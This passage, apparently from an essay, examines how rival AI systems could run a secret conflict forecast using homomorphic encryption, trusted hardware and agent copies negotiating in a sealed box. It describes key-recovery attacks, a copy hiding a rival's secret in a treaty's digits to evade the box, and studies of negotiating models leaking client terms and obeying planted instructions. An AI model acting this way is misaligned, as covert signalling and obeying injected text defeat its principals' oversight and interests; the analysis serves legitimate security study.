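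Errors grow much faster under multiplication. The numbers inside the two pairs are 603 and 399, and their product is 240,597. Both strengths carried a factor of 10, so the machine has to divide by 10 once, which leaves about 24,060 instead of 24,000. The errors of 3 and 1 have grown to 60, and the product comes out as 2,406 instead of 2,400. If A and B had multiplied their strengths by 1,000 rather than 10 and kept more digits, they could have tolerated an error of up to 500. But multiplying the result by A's strength once more would raise the error to about 10,800.

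The machine multiplies these numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting a pair (a; b) with the key s means computing b − a×s. The product of two such expressions contains an s² term, which an ordinary pair doesn't have. The machine converts the product back into an ordinary pair using an evaluation key, which is public and includes an encryption of s².

### Refreshing the noise

For a short simulation, A and B can leave enough room for the errors at the start. A long simulation would need enormous numbers to leave enough room. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, has the machine remove the errors without decrypting anything.

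Decryption is a program that takes a key and an encrypted number, multiplies, subtracts and rounds. The machine can run this program homomorphically if someone gives it an encrypted copy of the key. The output is the same hidden number in a new encryption. The rounding removes the old error, while running the program homomorphically adds a new one whose size doesn't depend on the size of the old one. If this leaves room for at least one more operation, the machine can keep calculating indefinitely by refreshing its numbers before the errors get too big.

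In Gentry's analogy, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the jeweller gives the worker a second box with the key to the first locked inside. The worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and continues working.

The decryption program in Gentry's simple scheme was slightly too long for the scheme to run on encrypted data. He shortened the program by publishing a hint about the key, which meant assuming that another mathematical problem was hard. It is also difficult to prove that encrypting a key under itself is safe, though Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme. Bootstrapping has long been the slowest part of the calculation, though *TUTTI* (2026) reports doing it in under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

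### A key that neither side holds

If A held the key, it could decrypt B's strength as soon as it obtained B's encrypted data. B could prevent this by running the simulation on its own computer and sending A only the encrypted verdict. But only A could decrypt the verdict, so it could announce a 0.6 chance of winning when the verdict was 0.4, and B would be unable to check.

Threshold decryption solves this by splitting the key. Suppose A picks 312 and B picks 525. The joint key is their sum, 837, which neither of them knows.

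1. A and B agree on the simulation and on a public random number. Each multiplies this number by its own half of the key, adds a small error and publishes the result. The sum of the two results serves as a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt.
2. A and B encrypt their private facts with the public key and send them to the machine.
3. The machine runs the simulation and returns the encrypted verdict, say (3,517; 4,331).
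4. A and B check that this came from the agreed simulation. Then A multiplies 3,517 by 312 and B multiplies it by 525. Each adds a small error and sends the other the result, which is 7,305 from A and 6,423 from B.
5. They add these numbers, which gives 3,728, and subtract that from 4,331. The answer is 603, which rounds to 600. A's chance of winning is 60 in 100.

The errors in step 4 protect the two halves of the key. Without its error of 1, A would have sent 7,304, and B could have worked out which number times 3,517 ends in those digits.

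The evaluation key takes more work to set up. In a scheme by Asharov and colleagues, described in *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019), the parties need two rounds of messages to create this key. Some earlier schemes had a trusted dealer who created the key and handed out the pieces, according to *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020). A and B could not use those schemes, because the dealer would know the whole key. Working software no longer needs a dealer. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives code for three sites that create a joint key and fit a statistical model, and all three must take part in decrypting the result.

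### Proving that the machine ran the agreed simulation

Homomorphic encryption doesn't guarantee that the machine runs the right program. If the machine belongs to B, B can return A's encrypted strength instead of the verdict, after adding an encryption of zero so that A can't recognise it. A then helps to decrypt it, and B learns that A's strength is 60.

B could also try to learn the joint key. In the toy scheme, the pair (9,999; 0) decrypts to 837, which is that key, and B could disguise this pair in the same way. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a similar attack on a real scheme. They also warn that an attacker can sometimes learn about the key without seeing what its false data decrypts to, by submitting data that fails to decrypt only for certain keys and noting whether the other side complains. So A should not help to decrypt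 any data until it knows where the data came from.

The simplest check is for A and B to repeat the work. The simulation runs on encrypted data and public keys, so each can run it on its own computers and compare the results, as long as the program makes no random choices of its own. Homomorphic encryption needs a lot of computing power, so this works only if both sides have enough.

Otherwise, the machine can attach a short mathematical proof that it followed the program. These proofs are difficult to produce because the usual proof systems use a different kind of arithmetic from the encryption. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks with two hidden layers, which needed between 48 and 192 multiplications of encrypted data. They found that a single processor thread could prove such a calculation in minutes, although they estimated some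 components rather than measuring them. The method they were improving on would have taken about 25 seconds on 48 threads to prove one multiplication.

Bootstrapping is harder to prove. *Northstar* (2026) reports that one general-purpose method took nearly half an hour to prove a single bootstrapping, and that a more specialised method didn't support bootstrapping. For now, such proofs suit a short forecasting formula much better than a long simulated war.

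A trusted execution environment could instead confirm that B ran the right program. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), the chip signs a record of the calculation, and the client checks the signature before decrypting the result. The data stays encrypted inside the chip, so someone who can only spy on the chip learns nothing. But if B could forge the chip's signature, it could again pass off A's strength as the verdict.

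None of these checks prevents input substitution. Viand and colleagues point out that a proof of this kind guarantees only that the result follows from some private input. A and B must also prove that they encrypted their inputs properly, because an input with too much error can make the verdict meaningless or trigger the failures that expose the key.

### Exact and approximate schemes

The schemes suit different calculations. BGV works exactly on whole numbers, so it is good at adding up numbers of machines or multiplying quantities. TFHE works exactly on bits and, according to *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026), can also look up a value in a table while it refreshes the noise. TFHE would suit questions such as whether an attack gets past a defence or which side wins.

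CKKS computes approximately on decimal numbers. It treats the encryption error as rounding error and never removes it, so a verdict of 0.6 might come out as 0.602. CKKS therefore needs less room for errors and less bootstrapping. It also packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and works on all of them at once. It seems the natural choice for a numerical forecast, since no model of a war between AI agents would be accurate to three decimal places.

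As Gentry noted, the machine in all these schemes has to process every input, because skipping one would reveal that it didn't matter. An ordinary simulation could stop once B's attack had failed, but an encrypted one has to continue as if the attack might have succeeded.

### How an approximate verdict can expose the key

The small error that CKKS leaves in its results can reveal the secret key. Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that someone who sees an encrypted result and its approximate decryption can often calculate the key.

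Suppose A and B had decrypted the verdict (3,517; 4,331) without adding any errors of their own. CKKS would return 602 rather than 600. B subtracts 602 from 4,331 and gets 3,729, which must be the last four digits of 3,517 times the key. Only 837 fits, so B has the key and can decrypt A's strength. If B had seen only the rounded 600, its equation would have been off by 2. The encryption is secure because equations with small unknown errors are hard to solve.

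Even a semi-honest B can do this. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main software libraries for CKKS, using common calculations such as the variance of 32,768 numbers. They ran it 100 times for each combination of settings, and for most combinations it recovered the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, most of it spent on encryption and the calculation rather than the attack. The attack sometimes failed in a few extreme settings, but they argued that a slower one would still work there in theory.

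The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS met the standard definition of security. But that definition doesn't consider an attacker who sees decrypted results, because with exact schemes this makes no difference. (Even exact schemes are safe only if decryption errors are extremely rare, and cryptographers have since recovered keys from some popular versions in which they weren't.)

Some developers responded by warning users to keep decrypted results private. A and B cannot do this, because the simulation is meant to give both of them the verdict. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes nearly the same situation, in which several organisations encrypt data under a common key and receive a model computed from all of it. Without extra protection, one of them may be able to use the model to recover the key and read the others' data.

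A and B can fix this by adding more noise before anyone sees the result. If they add 17 to the 602, they publish a verdict of 0.619, and B's equation for the key is wrong by an amount B doesn't know. As Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024) recount, Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell proved in 2022 that CKKS is secure if this noise is large enough. With a joint key, A and B can add it in step 4, where they need noise anyway to protect their halves of the key. Exact schemes also need noise in that step, since both sides see the verdict before rounding. Rounding then removes the noise in exact schemes, but in CKKS it stays in the verdict.

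The noise has to be much larger than the error it hides. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that makes the noise 2^64 times as wide as the error at the common 128-bit security level. A and B would then need about 64 extra bits in their encrypted numbers to keep the verdict equally precise. If they decrypted the same result repeatedly with fresh noise, B could average the noise away. More decryptions therefore require more noise, though *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) shows that the noise's width needs to grow only with the square root of the number of decryptions.

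This favours a conflict simulation, which releases a single verdict that needs only a couple of accurate digits. A and B would still have to choose the noise for the exact program they will run, since a longer calculation can produce larger errors. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) found a lot of confusion about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application. If A and B set it up wrongly, the verdict could look normal and still let B recover everything A had encrypted.

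## The case for trusted hardware

Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are slow because they make computers work on numbers they cannot read. A trusted execution environment lets the processor read the numbers but prevents everyone else from reading them, including the owner of the machine. A and B could write their conflict simulation in an ordinary programming language and run it at close to ordinary speed on servers they can already buy or rent. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a slowdown of 1 to 3% for large AI models on Nvidia's B200 processors with a good configuration, though they work for a confidential computing company.

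Speed matters because a realistic forecast would need far more input than the two sides' strengths. A could enter its network maps and a copy of its software, and B could enter a working exploit. The simulation could then run the exploit against the copy, so B could prove that the exploit works without revealing anything else about it to A. A might still cheat by entering a copy that is better defended than the software it really uses.

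### What the chip keeps out

Servers usually run virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read and change anything in their memory. If B owned the server, B could read A's strength from memory.

Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of a program from the hypervisor. The newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so most software runs unchanged. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works when the hypervisor is hostile.

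An AMD server chip contains a small security processor with its own firmware. When a protected virtual machine starts, the security processor generates a random key and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that connects the chip to its memory. The controller encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. Data stays unencrypted inside the chip, so the chip can compute on it as usual. If B's hypervisor reads the memory that holds A's 60, it gets only ciphertext.

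Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. B could therefore watch an address and notice when an earlier value reappeared there. Researchers have used such patterns to infer secrets. Newer AMD chips have an optional feature that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

Encryption alone does not stop B from tampering. Suppose strong B's strength falls from 90 to 50 during the simulated war. B's hypervisor could save the encrypted memory at the start and put it back later, restoring the 90 without being able to read it. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that lists which virtual machine owns each page of memory and the address where that page belongs. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's private pages. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the hardware raises an error inside the virtual machine, which should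 then shut down.

Intel's TDX works similarly. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a separate TDX module, rather than the hypervisor, controls the memory encryption. TDX can also store an authentication code with every 64 bytes of memory, which *TME-Box* (2024) describes as a way to detect changes.

### From the factory to a signed report

This helps A only if it knows that the server is running the agreed simulation in a protected virtual machine, and remote attestation provides the evidence. As the virtual machine loads, AMD's security processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of its contents, one page at a time. Each step combines the previous hash with the next page's contents and address, so changing a single byte changes the final hash.

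The chip then signs a report containing the hash. A can trust the signature because of a chain of keys that starts in the factory:

1. AMD burns secret values into each chip during manufacture. The design keeps all software from reading them.
2. The chip derives a signing key from these values and its firmware version. An update produces a new key, so A can reject reports signed under firmware with known flaws.
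3. AMD issues a certificate for the signing key. It signs this certificate with a key for that family of processors, and signs the family key with its root key.
4. A follows the signatures back from the report to the root key, using a copy of AMD's public root key that it obtained beforehand.

Intel's chain has the same structure. According to *SoK* (2025), Intel certifies a processor's key, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. A verifier can check a report without a constant connection to Intel, according to *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025).

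### The hardware on sale in 2026

Intel lists TDX as a feature of all its Xeon server processors from the fourth generation onwards, and of a few from the third. The Xeon 6 series uses 256-bit encryption keys, up from 128-bit in earlier generations. Customers can rent machines with TDX from Alibaba, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and Intel claims that most applications need no code changes. AMD has offered SEV-SNP since its third generation of EPYC server processors. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent machines with it.

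A large simulation would also need graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in modern AI. Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mode works only together with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU has its own identity key from the factory and signs its own attestation report. Existing applications run without modification, but much of the system is closed, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

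The H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). On the Blackwell B300, up to eight GPUs can work together on one customer's confidential workload. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers cannot yet use attestation to check the software that configures the links between the GPUs.

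Nvidia's current system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Nvidia claims that its confidential computing now covers the whole rack and says the system is in full production.

### A run between two rivals

Suppose A and B rent an AMD server from a cloud company. They could run the simulation as follows:

1. A and B agree on the program, read its source code and compile it separately. If both get the same hash, they have the same program, and neither has to take anyone's word for it. The compiler must produce an identical file every time, since even a timestamp would change the hash. The hash covers only what the virtual machine loads at the start, so the whole simulation has to be in there.
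2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The chip generates the memory key and hashes what it loads. A and B can also supply a signed copy of the expected hash, in which case the chip will not launch anything else. AMD's chip and firmware guarantee this step.
3. The program creates one pair of keys for receiving secrets and another for signing the verdict. The private halves never leave the virtual machine. It then asks the chip for an attestation report, which has room for 64 bytes of the program's choosing. The program fills them with a hash of its public keys and of two random numbers that A and B have just sent. AMD's signature now ties those keys to the agreed program, and the random numbers show that the report is new.
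4. A and B each check the report for themselves. They check the chain of signatures, the program's hash, the firmware version and their own random number. They also make sure that the debugging mode is off. If the simulation needs GPUs, the program has to check their reports before it sends them any secrets.
5. A encrypts its 60 with the program's public key, and B does the same with its 40 or 90. Ordinary encryption guarantees that only the program can read them. Each side also puts its name inside the encrypted message, so that B can't submit a copy of A's message as its own.
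6. Once the program has both inputs, it runs. If B is weak, it gives A a 0.6 chance of winning. The hash assures A and B that this is the program they agreed on, and the chip's memory protection stops the cloud company from altering the numbers partway through. Nobody guarantees that the run will finish, because the company can always turn off the server.
7. The program signs the verdict, encrypts a copy for each side and sends both. A can't later claim that the verdict was 0.8, because B can show the signature to anyone. The agreed code guarantees that the program sends both copies, but not that both arrive, since the cloud company controls the network.
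8. The program overwrites the inputs and shuts down, and the chip removes the memory key from the memory controller. Anyone who copied the encrypted memory has no key to read it with. A and B rely on AMD for the removal of the key and on the code they have read for the overwriting. They need both, because a chip also removes the key when the operator merely pauses one virtual machine to make room for another.

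The public keys in step 3 matter because attestation has to cover the endpoint that receives the data as well as the program, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) stresses. Otherwise B could send A a genuine report from the right program along with B's own public key. A would find nothing wrong with the report and would send its strength to B.

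### What attestation does not show

A valid report identifies the program but doesn't show that it works correctly. If the simulation contains a mistake, the chip will sign the hash of the faulty version. Bugs are especially dangerous here because B supplies part of the input, and might find a bug that lets a carefully malformed input take control of the program and send out A's secrets. The report would still be valid, because it describes the virtual machine as it was at the start.

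Running B's exploits inside the simulation would add to this danger. SEV-SNP partly addresses this by dividing a virtual machine into four levels of privilege. The exploit could run at a low level, while the code that holds the secrets and sends the verdict ran at a higher one, where the exploit couldn't reach its memory. A and B would still have to check that code. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that auditing a program and compiling it to obtain a trusted hash takes time and more expertise than most users have. Capable AI agents might find this easier, but one of them might find a bug and not tell the other.

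Even a correct program can leak information through its timing. Suppose the simulation stops as soon as one side collapses, which takes two minutes if B is weak and five if B is strong. The verdict might be drawn by a lottery that could give A the same result in either case, but A can still tell whether B is weak or strong from when the verdict arrives. Message length can also leak information. Encryption hides the contents of B's list of exploits, but a list of 500 makes a longer message than a list of 100.

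A and B can deal with these leaks by padding their inputs to a fixed size and releasing the verdict at a fixed time. Hiding the program's behaviour from whoever runs the server is harder. Asad and colleagues warn that a hypervisor can see which pages of memory a virtual machine uses and when, although it can't see what they contain. To keep this pattern from leaking information, the program would have to use the same pages in the same order whatever the inputs were. As with homomorphic encryption, it could no longer skip unnecessary work, so A and B would lose some of the speed that makes hardware attractive.

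Attestation also doesn't show whether the machine is physically secure. AMD's design assumes that whoever has the server will not attack the chip with specialist equipment, but B has a strong incentive to do so if it gets the chance. The attestation report proves that the chip is genuine but doesn't show where it is. Some cloud companies even use signing keys that don't identify the chip, to prevent customers from tracking individual machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes extending Intel's attestation to cover the environment in which a machine operates.

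### A secret model meets a secret test

A dispute in AI testing has already led to a system that runs one program on two parties' secrets. Companies that develop AI models often want to keep them private, and test owners want to keep their questions private because a model trained on those questions will get a misleadingly high score. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform on which both sides can encrypt their secrets to a key held inside a trusted execution environment. The environment decrypts the secrets, runs the test and releases the results for a public leaderboard.

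They compared this with an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party and with EzPC, a system for secure multiparty computation. The times are for one test item, and the amounts of data are for the whole test:

| Model | Third party | Trusted hardware | MPC | Data sent, third party or hardware | Data sent, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1,322 ms | 0.4 GB | 1,442 GB |
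| Airavata (text) | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12,157 ms | 25.6 GB | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12,269 ms | 25.5 GB | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 329 ms | 0.7 GB | 3,167 GB |

Trusted hardware added about 1% to the running time of Llama 2, the slowest model on ordinary hardware, and 18% to that of BERT-Base. MPC took between 229 and 1,439 times as long as trusted hardware. At these speeds, the full Llama 2 test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes on trusted hardware and more than 17 hours with MPC. The MPC tests used a fast connection of 24 gigabits a second. At one gigabit a second, the roughly 39 GB of messages that MPC needed for each Llama 2 item would take over five minutes to send.

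If anything, the comparison makes MPC look better than it should. EzPC assumed that both sides were semi-honest, and A and B would need a slower protocol that withstands malicious ones. It also required both sides to know the structure of the model, which trusted hardware can hide. But Rajore and colleagues assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed. They used public models and tests, so nobody had anything to gain from attacking it.

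TRUCE also suggests a limited defence against input substitution. The owner of a private test publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, and an auditor checks the quality of a random sample of its questions. The trusted execution environment can later check that it has received the same test, whereas an MPC protocol would need a zero-knowledge proof to do this. Similarly, if B committed to a list of its machines and an inspector verified the list, B could not enter a different one into the simulation, but it would have to let the inspector see the list.

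Since TRUCE, confidential computing has spread to much larger models. TRUCE's largest language model had 7 billion parameters and ran on a single H100. Asad and Grunseid ran one with 229 billion parameters on four and on eight B200s. Businesses are also adopting the technology. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

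## The case for AI agents that negotiate inside a sealed environment

A trusted execution environment that can run a large AI model could also run A and B. Each could send in a copy of itself, carrying all its secrets. The copies would show each other everything, work out who would win and agree on terms. The environment would then release the terms and delete the copies, so A and B would never learn what their copies had seen.

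Negotiating inside a sealed environment could avoid much of the preparation that the other methods need. A and B could let the copies decide which facts matter and how to measure them, instead of agreeing on this beforehand, because the copies would be able to see the facts.

### Negotiators who forget

Human negotiators would go home remembering any secrets a rival showed them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies games in which a player can take a pill that erases chosen memories, and the other players can see that it has done so. In one example, two countries might go to war because each hides its strength. Each sends a general to inspect the other's bases, including its secret weapons. The generals negotiate the result of the war and then forget what they saw, so neither side can use it to plan an attack. For people this is only a thought experiment, but a trusted execution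 environment can delete the copy of an AI agent that saw the secrets, and remote attestation lets the rival check beforehand that it will.

Forgetting can benefit the player who forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells a pill to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers will charge more on the second day if the customer buys on the first, so the customer is reluctant to buy on the first day. This shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day and earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is certain to forget charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5 in total. Like the customer, B will hold back as long as A can use what A learns.

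Forgetting can also give one side an unfair advantage. Suppose a buyer and a carpet seller are each waiting for the other to give in. If the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have waited, the buyer never finds a reason to concede, and the seller gives in after realizing this. Similarly, if A could forget B's refusals but B could not forget A's, A might capture most of the bargaining range. A and B would therefore want the same rules about forgetting to apply to both copies.

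### Revealing a secret only to a committed rival

Under the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, the country with the hidden weak point could admit inspectors without relying on forgetting, because its rival would already have committed not to attack it.

In this model, each player submits a commitment device, such as a program that will act on its behalf. The device determines which players learn its owner's private information and what action its owner takes, based on the other players' devices.

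Suppose A and B both want the treaty that gives A its chance of winning plus 0.05. B's device reveals B's strength and carries out the treaty if A's device is the one they agreed on. Otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. If A submits a different device, the result is a war, which gives A an expected 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The treaty gives A 0.57 on average, so A submits the agreed device. A's device likewise fights if B submits a different one, and both kinds of B also do better under the treaty than in war.

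DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any outcome that is feasible and interim individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan of action, possibly with a random element, would produce it. It is interim individually rational if each player, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also proved the converse, that every equilibrium outcome of these games meets both conditions.

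In the running example, the theorem covers peaceful agreements that give A an average of 0.42 to 0.62. At the top of this range, A gets 0.7 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one, which is the most each would concede. The bottom is below the 0.54 A expects from simply demanding 0.7, because B's device can commit B to fight even when B would rather accept. The theorem doesn't determine which agreement A and B will choose, so they still have to bargain.

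An earlier theorem by Forges covered players who can make commitments but can't prove their secrets. It also required outcomes to be incentive compatible, which means that no player can gain by pretending to have different private information. This is a serious restriction here, because a weak B would claim to be strong to get a larger share. A peaceful agreement would therefore have to give A the same share whatever B said, and that share could be no more than 0.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop this condition, and so allow the treaty above, because a weak B in their model cannot convincingly pretend to be strong.

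However, this works only because the model assumes there is no input substitution. B can stay silent about its strength but cannot lie about it. Copies might make lying harder, since A's copy could question B's copy and read its code. But B's strength lies mostly in machines outside the environment. A weak B could edit its copy's memory before sending it in, so that the copy sincerely believed B's strength was 90.

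### Programs that simulate each other

Each device in the theorem cooperates only if the other device is exactly the one specified in its design. If the devices were programs that compared each other's source code, A and B could go to war because one programmer had named a variable differently.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other side's program and cooperates if that program cooperates. Cooperating means revealing the owner's secrets and carrying out the agreement. But if both sides used such a program, A's program would simulate B's program simulating A's program, and so on forever.

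To stop this, they adapted an idea of Caspar Oesterheld's. At each level of simulation, the program has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking. The program one level up then gets cooperation as the result of its simulation and cooperates too, and so on up to the real decision. The programs share a source of random numbers, so they all skip the check at the same level. The design hides the level from the programs, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real decision.

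A cheat can exploit the times when the other program doesn't check. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that this raises its average payoff by at most u((1−ε)^−2 − 1), where u is the largest payoff any player could get. If ε is 0.01, this is about 2% of u. In the running example u is the full stakes, so the cheat gains at most about 0.02, or a fifth of what each side loses by fighting. The program also has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of revealing its owner's secrets to a cheat.

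A smaller ε would reduce both risks but lengthen the calculation. With ε at 0.01, the simulations end once a 1-in-100 event happens on two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. The number of simulated programs grows exponentially with the number of levels, so A and B would have to store and reuse results. Raising ε to 0.1 would cut the average to 110 levels, but a cheat could then gain up to 23% of u.

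### A box that deletes its contents

If B can run an AI agent's program, B can also read it, and the code may contain the agent's secrets. To protect those secrets, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could either keep their strategy and secrets in separate modules and show only the strategy, or put copies of themselves in a secure box.

The copies in the box can read each other's full code but can't do anything outside the box. They work out what each agent's commitment device would do, then tell the original agents what actions they will each take and any secrets that their devices disclose. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator, because the copies make all the decisions and the box only guards the copies.

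DiGiovanni and Clifton point to versions of secure multiparty computation for machine learning as one possible way to build the sealed environment. Another is smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that keep their data private.

The box would have to detect forbidden messages, which could be difficult. A's copy could discover B's weak point and hide its location in the terms of the treaty. For example, if the weak point could be in one of two places, A and its copy might agree beforehand that a share ending in an even digit means the first and an odd digit means the second. The copy could then push for 0.66 rather than 0.65 to signal the first. Allowing only a few possible outputs would limit how much information a copy could leak.

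A would also need evidence that the code in the box controls how B behaves outside it. Otherwise B could send in a peaceful copy and break the treaty afterwards. Even accurate copies might not understand each other's commitments, which may be implicit in a neural network's huge number of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that developers may have to coordinate to make their agents' commitments readable. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the resulting commitments may be incompatible.

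### Selling an invention without giving it away

An inventor with an idea to sell has much the same problem as B. A buyer won't pay for the idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses how AI agents in a trusted execution environment could get around this problem.

In their model, the inventor can earn only part of the invention's value without the buyer's investment. The buyer can take anything the inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and they don't trade. The trusted execution environment changes this as follows:

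1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the environment, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. If either walks away, it deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 and the inventor could earn 0.4 alone. The agents split the gain of 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues proved that the inventor reveals everything in the only equilibrium if the environment is secure enough and the agents serve their owners perfectly.

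A and B would need to change the last step, because B wants to keep its weapon secret even if they reach a deal. The environment would have to delete the secrets whether or not they agree, and release only the treaty.

Stephenson and colleagues also considered using cryptography to prove facts about the invention without revealing it, but this helps only if the buyer asks the right questions. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and an elephant could meet both conditions. An agent that can see the product will know what else to ask, which is probably the main advantage of sending copies into the box.

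A fixed conflict simulation includes only the factors its designers thought of. If B's strength comes from a kind of attack that A has never heard of, A could not have written it into the program, but a copy of A could examine it inside the sealed environment.

Real hardware has flaws, so the model splits the secret among several providers. In a rough worked example, any three of five providers could collude to reconstruct it. They would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, in which case each would lose $7.5 billion of future business, so collusion is unprofitable if the secret is worth less than about $1 billion. An inventor whose secret is worth more should reveal only part of it.

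These assumptions, which Stephenson and colleagues call "somewhat ad hoc", fit A and B poorly. A war between powerful AI systems could easily involve more than $1 billion. A might also hack the providers, and then the providers' fear of losing customers would not protect B. B also might not be able to reveal only part of its secret, since half an exploit may prove nothing.

The agents can also make mistakes. In the model, the buyer's agent offers too much or too little by a random amount. The inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, and the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. If the fair price is 60% of an invention's value and the best possible invention is worth 1, the buyer still gains on average as long as the errors are smaller than 0.6 in either direction, compared with 0.4 without a budget. But half of the offers are too low, so half of the deals fail, and for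 A and B a failed deal could mean war.

### How current models behave

These errors are random and average out to zero, whereas a rival would try to cause errors that favoured it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight language models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Depending on the model, they revealed the worst terms the client would accept in 2 to 80% of negotiations. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the client, such as getting permission first. When the other side planted instructions in its messages, the models followed them in 5 to 57% of cases.

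Liu turned off extended reasoning where possible and tested no proprietary models, so the best agents may do better. But the copies in a sealed box would read everything their rival sent, including its code, so the rival could plant instructions in many places.

Copies also have to recognise when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to play an inventor's agent replying to a buyer who wanted technical details. They used ten inventions and four descriptions of the environment, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0, if it revealed nothing, to 1, if it revealed everything. These are the average scores for five of the models and for all ten:

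| Model | Told it is unprotected | Told it is in a TEE | Also told that attestation passed | Also told that attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

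An ideal agent would reveal almost nothing when messages might leak and almost everything after a successful attestation. None of the models came close. GPT-5.2 revealed more than half of the details even when told that the messages might leak. On average, an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by 0.142, and a successful attestation raised it by only another 0.023. Seven models revealed more after the attestation passed and three revealed less. All ten revealed less when it failed.

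The models had some reason to be wary, because a successful attestation reached them as text, which anyone who controlled the prompt could have forged. A and B could check the attestation themselves before sending in their copies, but the copies would still have to trust that this check had happened.

Bottazzi and Park did not use a real trusted execution environment, partly because outsiders could not have read the replies inside one. They also measured only one reply to one message, and a model might withhold details for reasons other than distrust. But an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, was also discouraging. When players could negotiate in a sealed environment, they exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances.

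### A trusted model in place of the protocol

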